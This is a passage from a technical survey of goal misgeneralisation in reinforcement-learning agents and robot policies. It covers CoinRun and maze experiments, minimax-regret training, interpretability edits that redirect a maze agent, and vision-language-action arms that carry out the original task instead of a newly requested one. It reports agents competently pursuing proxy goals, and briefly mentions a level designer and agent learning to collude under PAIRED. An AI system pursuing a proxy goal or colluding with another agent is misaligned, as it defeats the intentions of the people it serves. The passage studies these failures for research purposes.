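If these agents fail because the intended goal and the proxy coincided in training, adding a few levels where they differ should help. Koch and colleagues trained additional CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues write in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that 2% is enough to prevent the failure in this game.

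Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in a level, including where it had never found one in training. The network, algorithm and reward were unchanged, so the original agent's failure did not come from an inability to see coins or to learn to reach them.

The remedy requires the designers to know which two things to separate, or at least to vary enough of the environment to separate them by luck. A proxy can also survive when the training does contain evidence against it, as in another game from Shah and colleagues. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave protection but no points. During the 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In a 200-step test, the agent often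 destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

The reward was correct throughout training, since apples earned points and shields never did. But situations without monsters were too rare to have much effect on what the agent learned. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered such situations regularly and collected apples as intended.

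### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues stated this as a theorem. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also achieves the intended goal perfectly. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β after deployment. Total reward per level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

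Ordinary training aims to maximise average reward, but in practice it stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the proxy has no loss on non-distinguishing levels and a loss of at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. After deployment, its average loss exceeds βC.

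Suppose that 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner and that training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 and passes. If 95% of mazes after deployment have the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each, its average loss is more than 0.76. (The theorem only says that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on the network and the algorithm.)

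The proposed alternative minimises *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the policy earns there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here θ is a level and V is the expected reward. An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to minimise this worst-case regret, an objective called *minimax regret*. The corner-seeking mouse now fails, because the adversary can give it mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy that is optimal in every level has no regret, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has at most ε regret on any mixture of levels. This assumes that the policy observes the whole level. For an agent with a partial view, such as a robot with a camera, the bound has to allow for some unavoidable regret.

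To test this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the dish was the proxy. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

Agents given ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels misgeneralised in the corner game and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that misgeneralised still did well on ordinary levels and earned a high proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skill but were using it for the wrong goal. The threshold varies by game, and the 2% from CoinRun would have been too little in the corner game or in keys and chests.

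The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. The simpler method could only reuse levels already in the training mixture, while the more advanced one also made small changes to them. In the corner game, both methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best combination was the advanced method with an exact calculation of the highest possible reward. It avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

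That exact calculation required a program that solved every level, and such a program would rarely be available for a realistic task. The practical version estimated the highest possible reward from the agent's best result in the level so far. This failed in keys and chests, where the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests in a large maze, the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck, so the estimate was too low, the estimated regret was small, and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered.

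The method also needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. The method doesn't help if no such level appears in the mixture and the adversary's changes can't create one.

Estimating regret remains the weak point. An early method, PAIRED, estimates it as the difference between two agents' scores on the same level, and rewards a level designer for making this difference large. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how this gives the designer a reason to help one agent succeed, and the designer and that agent can learn to collude. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that current estimates miss challenging levels and proposed one that performed better, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve performance in general, so it is still unclear how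 much the new estimate would help against proxy goals.

### Asking which goal was meant

Another group of remedies supplies the missing information from outside. Armstrong and colleagues used a method called ACE, which works in four steps.

1. The agent trains on normal CoinRun levels with the coin at the end.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right, and stores pictures from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward there.
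3. ACE compares these pictures with the training data and produces two hypotheses about what earned the reward. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical picture for each hypothesis and picks the right one. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

This agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for the program that moved right at random. An agent that maximised the average of the two hypotheses, without a human choosing between them, reached 65.42%. The original rewards and some unlabelled pictures were therefore enough to identify the coin as a possible goal, and a human could then select it by choosing between two options. This supports the view that the standard agent's failure came from an ambiguity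 in its training.

However, the agent practised in the new environment, which may explain part of its improvement. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check, and the test covered only one game. In a house full of objects, the list of possible goals would be much longer than two, and the method helps only if the list includes the right one.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the person with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. They trained a mouse with the cheese in an upper-right region and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. They paused training after two thirds of the 75 million steps and queried GPT-4 about how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, its response included the fact that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

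They then let the mouse run through mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of routes. They used GPT-4's preferences to train a *reward model*, a network that gives higher scores to the kind of route GPT-4 preferred. The mouse finished training in the original mazes, with this model's scores as its reward.

Compared with normal training, this improved performance on randomly placed cheese for seven of the ten region sizes, most for size 4. It made no difference for size 1, where the cheese was always in the same spot. In those mazes, every route to the corner also leads to the cheese, so the mouse can't learn the difference even from a reward model that distinguishes them. With the largest regions, the mouse learned to find the cheese under normal training, so there was less to correct.

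GPT-4 judged whether 100 example routes reached the cheese, which half of them did, and was right about 77% of them, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do. Language models have improved so much since then that these percentages are a poor guide to the method's present limits, but the failure at size 1 would remain even with a perfect judge.

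Neither approach helps an agent that meets an ambiguous situation for the first time after deployment. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes agents that ask for help when they are uncertain, and reports that this mostly works but has substantial weaknesses. One likely difficulty is that an agent may be quite certain of the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent seemed to be when it did not pause at the coin.

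### What changes when the agent is told its target

Like Brown and Young's maze agents, the CoinRun agent received no target as input, so it did not disregard an instruction when it ran past the coin. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to choose the coin over the end of the level, and they think this ambiguity makes the problem hard.

A target-conditioned agent is told which target to find, and its reward depends on that target. If a robot starts in the same hallway each time and is given "towel" in half of its episodes and "kettle" in the other half, always walking to the bathroom fails half the time. Training is therefore much less likely to produce an agent that follows a simple proxy such as "go right".

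This protection comes from varying the target, and adding an instruction alone would not provide it. If every CoinRun episode had come with the word "coin", the network could have ignored the word because it never changed. Even when the instruction varies, an agent can still learn a proxy. If every mug in training stands beside the sink, the robot may learn that "mug" means that spot, however many other targets it has learned.

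In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often impossible to explain which one they chose. Dorn and colleagues propose that subtle features of the environment act like hidden instructions. The maze network of Mini and colleagues fits this idea, since the distance to the cheese helped determine whether the network went to the cheese or to the corner.

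Target-conditioned agents can also fail in a way that the CoinRun agent could not. The network may respond to an unfamiliar target with behaviour it learned for a familiar one, as the switch rule does in the corridor, so the agent pursues a goal that was correct for another instruction. The features the network uses to tell targets apart determine which familiar target's behaviour it repeats.

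## Which features of a trained target carry over to new objects

A robot that learned to fetch white mugs might go to a blue mug, a white bowl, or neither, depending on which features its network learned to respond to. Brown and Young studied this with their maze agents, which receive no target as input and learn what to seek from reward alone. The objects in their mazes had only a colour and a shape, so they could test every combination.

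### Twelve training objects and 276 test pairs

The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), for a total of 12. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent, one for each red or black object, and trained each copy on its object for another 3 million steps. This gave them 12 original agents and 96 retrained copies, or 108 in total. For a later part of the analysis, they added 190 more agents to include training mazes with a *distractor*, a second object that gave no reward.

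The tests also used green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes per pair, in mazes that contained both objects, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all 298 agents. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Most of these mazes had no right answer, because training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects. The agents could have wandered about, or chosen too inconsistently for any goal to explain their choices.

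### One score per object

To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If the scores describe the agent well, the probability that it chooses object A over object B is

$$\sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose an agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 1 for a blue cross and 0 for a black ring. It should choose the red cross over the blue one σ(1) = 73% of the time, the blue cross over the ring equally often, and the red cross over the ring σ(2) = 88% of the time. If it usually chose the ring over the red cross, no set of scores could fit all three results. There are only 24 scores to fit 276 probabilities, so the fit will be poor unless the preferences are coherent.

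Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. They used the Elo system, which ranks chess players with the same formula in different units. Averaged over all agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

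The agents had coherent preferences but typically left most objects alone. On average, objects scored below zero, the fixed score for running out of time. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more objects.

### Old goals and shared features

To measure the influence of a feature, Brown and Young averaged an agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Among agents that trained on a single object, shape usually carried over more strongly than colour. For example, the agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

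Agents kept earlier goals after retraining. An agent that trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross went for crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the whole set of retrained agents by comparing them with agents trained the same way, except that their first object lacked the feature in question.

The outcome was different when the two training objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red grew instead. The agent already went to red things, so it reached the red crosses from the start and probably had little pressure to learn their shape. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward often fell sharply when the object changed, but sometimes it did not, because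 the new object had a feature the agent already pursued.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When the two objects shared a feature, crosses often had much less influence if they came second than first. When the objects had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

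### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates the training with ten numbers, called *latent variables*, in place of the real network's 4.8 million weights.

1. A list φ of ten entries describes each object, with one entry for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 everywhere else.
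2. The object's value is v = φ · Sw. Here w contains the latent variables, and S is a table of numbers that sets how strongly the agent learns each feature and how learning one feature affects the others. All agents share the same S.
3. To simulate training on an object g, the method changes w in small steps that increase an objective J, given below.
4. If the agent trained on a second object, the simulation continues from the current w with the new object as its goal.
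5. In a test with objects A and B, the predicted probabilities of reaching A, B or neither are proportional to e^(v_A), e^(v_B) and 1.

For training without a distractor, the objective is

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad p = \sigma(v_g), \qquad h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where p is the probability that the simulated agent reaches its goal. The second term, h(p), is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when p is one half. It keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and the number τ sets how strongly it does so. If the training maze contains a distractor, p becomes the probability of choosing the goal over both the distractor and doing nothing, so training also pushes down the value of the distractor.

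The direction in which w changes is

$$\nabla J = p\,(1-p)\,(1-\tau v_g)\; S^{T}\phi_g$$

This is zero when v_g = 1/τ, so training stops there. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives the goal a final value of 1.43 and a success probability of 81%. The method reaches this value with the smallest possible change to w. If an object's value is already nearly 1.43 when its training begins, w hardly changes, which is how the model reproduces blocking.

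How much value each feature gains depends on the table SSᵀ, which Brown and Young interpret as a measure of similarity between features. In the fitted table, the entry for cross with itself is 8.88, for red with itself 4.52, and for red with cross −0.41. For a red cross, the share of red is therefore 4.52 − 0.41 = 4.11 and that of cross is 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47. Dividing 1.43 in these proportions gives 0.47 to red and 0.97 to cross. (This starts all the latent variables at zero for simplicity. Their fitted starting value is −0.372.)

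The next table continues the calculation for other training histories, again with Brown and Young's fitted numbers and a start at zero.

| Simulated training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

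The simulation matches the real agents in several ways. In both, cross counts for more than red after training on the red cross, and red counts for more than diamond after training on the red diamond. After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the second stage adds only 0.83 and cross ends up at 0.36. When training starts with the red cross, the value of cross is still 0.82 at the end.

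These values also predict choices between objects that the agent never sought in training. For the agent in the top row, a blue cross has a value of 0.90 and a red ring 0.35, after small deductions for blue and ring respectively. The agent should therefore reach the blue cross first in 50% of episodes, the red ring first in 29%, and neither in 21%, based on weights of about 2.45, 1.42 and 1 for these outcomes.

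### How close the predictions come

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value together, 57 numbers in all, to the choices of all 298 agents. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares. The table compares their method with simpler versions and with two lower limits.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
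| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 |
| Features do not affect one another | 0.177 |
| Both stages count, but not their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Limit with a separate value for each agent and feature | 0.125 |
| Limit with a separate value for each agent and object | 0.092 |

The two limits come from fitting values directly to each agent's choices, which takes 2,980 values for the first limit and 7,152 for the second. Latent policy gradients close 89% of the gap in error between equal probabilities and the first limit, with a small fraction of the values. The error was almost the same, at 0.153, for agents left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and then predicted the choices of agents with two, the error rose to 0.185, still about half the error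 from equal probabilities.

An agent's first goal clearly matters, since ignoring it raised the error to 0.204. The order of the goals matters much less, because ignoring it made almost no difference. Order visibly affects some agents but explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young suspect that their model does not fully capture these effects.

The method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs when near-ties were judged by the share of all episodes, and in 79.0% when judged by the share of episodes in which the agent reached either object. The model's preferred object is the same in both calculations, so the difference must come from which pairs count as near-ties. The lower figure includes pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object but reached one more often than the other.

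All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm, and they trained in one kind of maze in at most two stages. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. It can't represent an agent that goes to red crosses and blue rings but ignores blue crosses and red rings, because each pair contains the same four features and so has the same total value. A version with combinations of features had a higher error (0.161), but it also left out the effects of one feature on another, so the combinations may not have caused the higher error. A bigger obstacle for household robots is that the experimenters knew every relevant feature in advance. A toaster has no agreed list of features, and its position beside a kettle may matter as much as its shape.

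### The yellow line and the colour channels

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so a preference like the red-diamond agent's might not recur in a second training run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this variation between training runs in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They started from one of Langosco and colleagues' altered mazes, where an agent trained on a yellow line generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. It seemed to have learned the colour and ignored the shape.

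That result was weaker than it looked, because the agent often had no red line to choose. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line completely about half the time, and the gem only about 20% of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. They trained 100 agents on a yellow line, changing only the *random seed*, which sets the network's initial weights and the choice of training mazes. They then tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, while random movement took 96, so a loss of skill would be easy to notice. Agents heading for one object accidentally stepped on another about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of mazes counted as a full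 preference.

Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several that navigated well had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. This split could mean that some had learned shape and others colour, or it could come from how they detected the line. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of red and green light, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids. A green line looks exactly like the training line to an agent that learned to find it in the green grid. An agent that used the red grid may find the green line almost impossible to detect, but can easily see the yellow gem.

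To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one should be using the green grid, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. These agents generally did, but the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, so something else must account for the rest. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned the shape and also favoured green.

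The explanation also failed another test. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which on a black background appears only in the red grid, so they had no choice of grid. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they still split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

Some preferences were very rare. Out of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would probably miss such a case.

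Colour therefore dominated in many of these agents, while shape usually dominated in Brown and Young's. The two studies used different networks, mazes and objects, and no experiment has shown which of these differences is responsible. Brown and Young's averages over many agents are more reliable than their results for single agents, but may apply only to the crosses and diamonds they used.

### Redirecting the mouse from inside the network

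We can tell from an agent's choices which objects it favours, but not how its network represents them. Mini and colleagues looked inside the network that steers a mouse through a maze, sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the upper right corner. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for path length. Visual closeness apparently has its own influence, even though the network receives a picture of the whole maze and could have relied on path length alone.

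Each of the 11 channels that track the cheese is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that works like a rough map of the maze. In one of them, positive numbers mark the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse by raising a single number in that grid to 5.5.

Success was measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the chosen place. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all places, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. This is far from complete control, since if every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path without a detour only about 1% of the time. Places near the route to the upper right corner were the easiest to steer towards, so the edit seems to compete with the mouse's tendency to go to the corner.

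In a second kind of edit, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's internal values, or *activations*, with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese present and once without it. They subtracted the second set from the first to get a *cheese vector*. If two of the activations were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took.

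Subtracting the cheese vector in 100 mazes greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Further tests suggest that the edit removed information about where the cheese was, rather than the mouse's desire for it. Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was in the same place, but usually not if it was elsewhere. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had almost no effect. Both results make sense if the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a particular spot, since subtracting it would remove that information and adding it would supply nothing new. Subtracting the vector is not fully equivalent to removing the cheese, however, because the edited network sometimes behaved differently from an unedited one in a maze without cheese.

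An edit that seems to change an agent's goal may only stop the agent from recognising an object. An observer can't tell which happened from behaviour alone, because the mouse walks competently to the corner in both cases.

Mini and colleagues also obtained a vector for the corner by extending the maze further towards the top right and comparing the activations. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the network handles the two goals at least partly separately.

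### Several targets in the same channels

An agent with several possible targets may represent them differently. In Heist, another game from the same collection, the agent has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach a gem. Researchers trained a smaller network on this game and tested it in a maze with four arms and no locks, where it could go directly to any of the four objects. It still went to the blue key first in 93% of episodes.

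In the network's first layer, some channels detected one particular object, such as the blue key. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, and the strength of the response varied by object. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of episodes. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate, although these edits pushed the network well outside its normal range.

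Negative numbers in these channels marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set the numbers to zero for three of the four arms, the agent always went to the remaining arm, whichever objects the other three contained. These channels seem to be where the network converts information about which object comes next into a map of where to go.

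*Linear probes* are simple classifiers trained to read information from each layer of the network. They identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy from one of the image-processing layers. They predicted the direction of the next move best from a later layer, near the output, with 67.3% accuracy. The network apparently determines which object to seek before it determines which way to turn.

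*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* demonstrates that a successful probe does not prove that a network represents its goal. It describes an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game. Probes predicted from the agent's activations what it was likely to pursue, but probes given only the game's raw observations did just as well. The situation usually made the next sensible goal obvious. Using the probes' results to edit the activations did not redirect the agent.

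Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. But each set of weights worked for one particular goal, and the researcher found no general mechanism that could be set to pursue any goal. The researcher interprets the weights as closer to reflexes.

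These networks therefore do not all represent the target in the same place. The maze network marks the position of the cheese in several channels, the later layers of the Heist network use the same channels for all its objects, and the Craftax agent's goals seem to lie in its weights. None of these agents receives a target as input, whereas a target-conditioned policy receives an embedding of a word such as "toaster", which an experimenter can replace with "kettle" without editing the network. To find the toaster, the network still has to connect that embedding to a place in the current view, as the maze network does for cheese.

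## Whether the drop on unseen targets is goal misgeneralisation

An agent given the word "toaster" might walk past a toaster and stop at a microwave. It may have mistaken the microwave for a toaster, or the unfamiliar word may have caused it to seek microwaves. The episode is scored as a failure in both cases, so success rates alone can't show that the drop is goal misgeneralisation.

### The argument in four premises

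The case for the label has four premises:

1. The agent still navigates competently when its target is unseen.
2. Where it goes depends on how its network has learned to interpret the target.
3. For an unseen target, that interpretation can be wrong.
4. In the episodes that fail, the wrong interpretation picks out something definite, and the agent heads for it.

The first premise holds for the better agents of 2026. The camera-only agent that Liu and colleagues diagnosed came close to an unseen target in about three quarters of its episodes. The premise fails for some older agents, such as those of Siriwardhana and colleagues, which were not clearly better than random movement at finding new targets. Good search is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert that Liu and colleagues' agent copied explores in the same way for every target. An agent whose only goal was to see new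 rooms could therefore satisfy this premise too.

The second premise is true of any policy that uses its target input at all. For the third, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe one way in which the interpretation could go wrong. They study robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*, which are vision-language models fine-tuned to output movements. An idealised *lookup policy* compares a new instruction ℓ with the training instructions ℓ_j and behaves as it learned to for the closest one:

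$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi(a \mid k(\ell)), \qquad k(\ell) = \arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell), f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here f turns an instruction into an embedding and d is the distance between two embeddings. The lookup policy extends the corridor's switch rule to more targets. In the earlier example with short word embeddings, "toaster" was much closer to "coffee machine" than to "sofa", so a lookup policy trained on coffee machines and sofas would treat a request for a toaster as one for a coffee machine.

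The fourth premise is the doubtful one. An agent that passes its target and keeps searching until time runs out may not be heading for anything in particular. Its behaviour can be explained just by its failing to recognise the target.

Even an agent that stops at a specific wrong object may have the right goal. A guest sent to fetch sugar may bring back salt because the jars have no labels. If you label the jars, he brings the sugar, but a guest who misheard the request as "salt" still brings salt. Correcting an agent's recognition can therefore help distinguish a mistaken belief from a wrong goal. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they gave an agent correct text about the objects in view, and the stops in the wrong place disappeared. However, they trained that agent with the text from the start, so the result doesn't show what the camera-only agent was heading for.

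The correct text does not show that the agent could already recognise the target, because the text supplied that recognition. It therefore differs from the prompts that, for Shah and colleagues, can show that an agent was capable all along. By their criterion, failing to recognise a toaster is a capability failure unless there is other evidence that the agent could recognise one.

The two kinds of failure also overlap. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about agents that set their own targets while planning. Judging whether a target is reachable takes skill, but poor judgement also leads the agent to pursue targets it should have rejected. A navigator's decision to stop is similar, because it depends on skill in recognition and also determines which object the agent treats as its target.

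### Can an agent have the wrong goal after being told the right one?

Recent experiments with robot arms are evidence that an agent can have the wrong goal even if it was rewarded in training only for reaching whatever it was told to find. They count against the objection that such an agent, told to find a toaster, can only carry out the instruction badly.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested four policies in LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated scenes with six objects each, and two of those policies on real robots. The table shows which object the arm clearly approached or tried to handle, as a percentage of trials.

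| Setting | Policy | Newly requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The arms could still perform the task, and in simulation they completed it with the original object in 70% to 95% of trials. Only the combination of scene and request was new. All the simulated objects had appeared in training, so none was an unseen target.

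In many robot datasets, a scene nearly always comes with the same request, so a policy can succeed by doing whatever the scene usually calls for. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, describe this problem much as Zhou and colleagues did for distant targets, in terms of how much information the instruction adds about the action once the robot has the current picture. If the picture alone determines the action, the instruction adds none, and a network can ignore it without doing any worse on the training data. Glossop and colleagues note that this can also happen in navigation, for instance if a robot is told to go to a door only when a door is visible.

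Jiang and colleagues used simple classifiers to identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal states. This may not show that the policies had found the object in the image, because the instruction named it and a classifier could have picked up the name alone. The network's attention for the target word also sometimes stayed on the original object. The arms may therefore never have learned to locate these objects by name, but they still carried out a different task competently.

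Navigation agents in HM3D-OVON have less opportunity to learn this proxy. They start at random points in buildings full of possible targets, so they can seldom tell from the view which one they have to find. LIBERO-Goal is a closer comparison because its ten tasks share one scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original task fell from about 97% to between 4% and 12% in LIBERO-Goal, but stayed between 49% and 87% in LIBERO-Object. The policies evidently use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't identify the task.

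Using the instruction doesn't guarantee that they follow it. Chen and colleagues changed scenes or instructions in 381 trials with π0.5, mostly so that the trained behaviour no longer fitted. The arm repeated the original task in 52% of trials, performed another task from its training in 15%, and mixed familiar behaviours in about 2%. It did what was required, or nearly so, in 27%, and its movements were incoherent in only 4%. In LIBERO-Goal it often switched to another trained task, which is what a lookup policy would do with an unfamiliar request. (The team chose these trials to provoke failures, so the percentages don't predict how often the arm would fail in ordinary use.)

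When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so it wasn't simply replaying memorised movements. In nine trials they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm went for the object that now stood in the old target's place and corrected for the shift. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a shortcut reward function, from learning only a shortcut policy. An arm that adjusts its movements to reach the wrong object behaves more as if it had a wrong goal than as if it had only a shortcut policy.

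Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal states from which π0.5 chooses its movements with states computed for a different task. The arm then ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, so the experiment shows only that these states influence where the arm goes.

### Five kinds of failure

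Navigation agents fail on unseen targets in at least five distinguishable ways. For each, the table lists the ordinary explanation and the further evidence that would make goal misgeneralisation the better explanation.

| What the agent does | Ordinary explanation | Evidence for goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Searches until time runs out | It searched badly, or never had the target in view | It keeps returning to one kind of object or place, in new buildings too |
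| Passes a visible target | It did not recognise the target | Its internal activity shows that it detected the target, and it continues to another identifiable object |
| Reaches the target, leaves and stops elsewhere | It reached the target by accident | It stops at the same kind of object in most such episodes |
| Stops at a similar object | It confused the two objects | It can tell them apart and still chooses the wrong one when both are in view |
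| Walks to a trained target | That object was on its route, or usually stands near the requested one | It goes there even when the object is in an unusual place, and more often than it would with no target |

Running out of time is the type of failure least likely to be goal misgeneralisation, and it can be very common. In *MemoNav* (2022), whose agent searched for places shown in pictures, 49.1% of failures came from exploring for too long. The agent stopped in the wrong place in 34.2%, passed a target it had observed in 13.5%, and stopped slightly too far away in 3.2%. The wrong stops are inconclusive too, because we can't tell from their number whether the agent stopped at random spots or always at the same kind of object.

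*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) shows a better way to record failures. In one set of trials, a robot arm had to pick up one of three drinks, and the researchers recorded which drink it went for, if any, as well as whether it succeeded. When told to pick up the Fanta, the arm went for the Fanta nine times, succeeding six times, and picked up the Coke once. The 60% success rate alone does not distinguish the three failed attempts to pick up the Fanta from the one wrong choice. A navigation benchmark could do the same by recording which object is nearest to where the agent stops.

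Modular systems make one of these failures easier to diagnose. When StopWatch stopped far from any book, its perception model's output showed that it was pursuing the intended goal but acting on false information. An end-to-end policy has no separate perception output to check. DAgRL often left unseen targets after reaching them, which could have been because it was pursuing something else, or because it had arrived by accident and later mistook another object for its target.

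Few published episodes belong in the last row. Two possible examples are the search for a knife that ended at some bread and TDANet's turn towards a towel, but in both cases the familiar object is also often found near the requested one.

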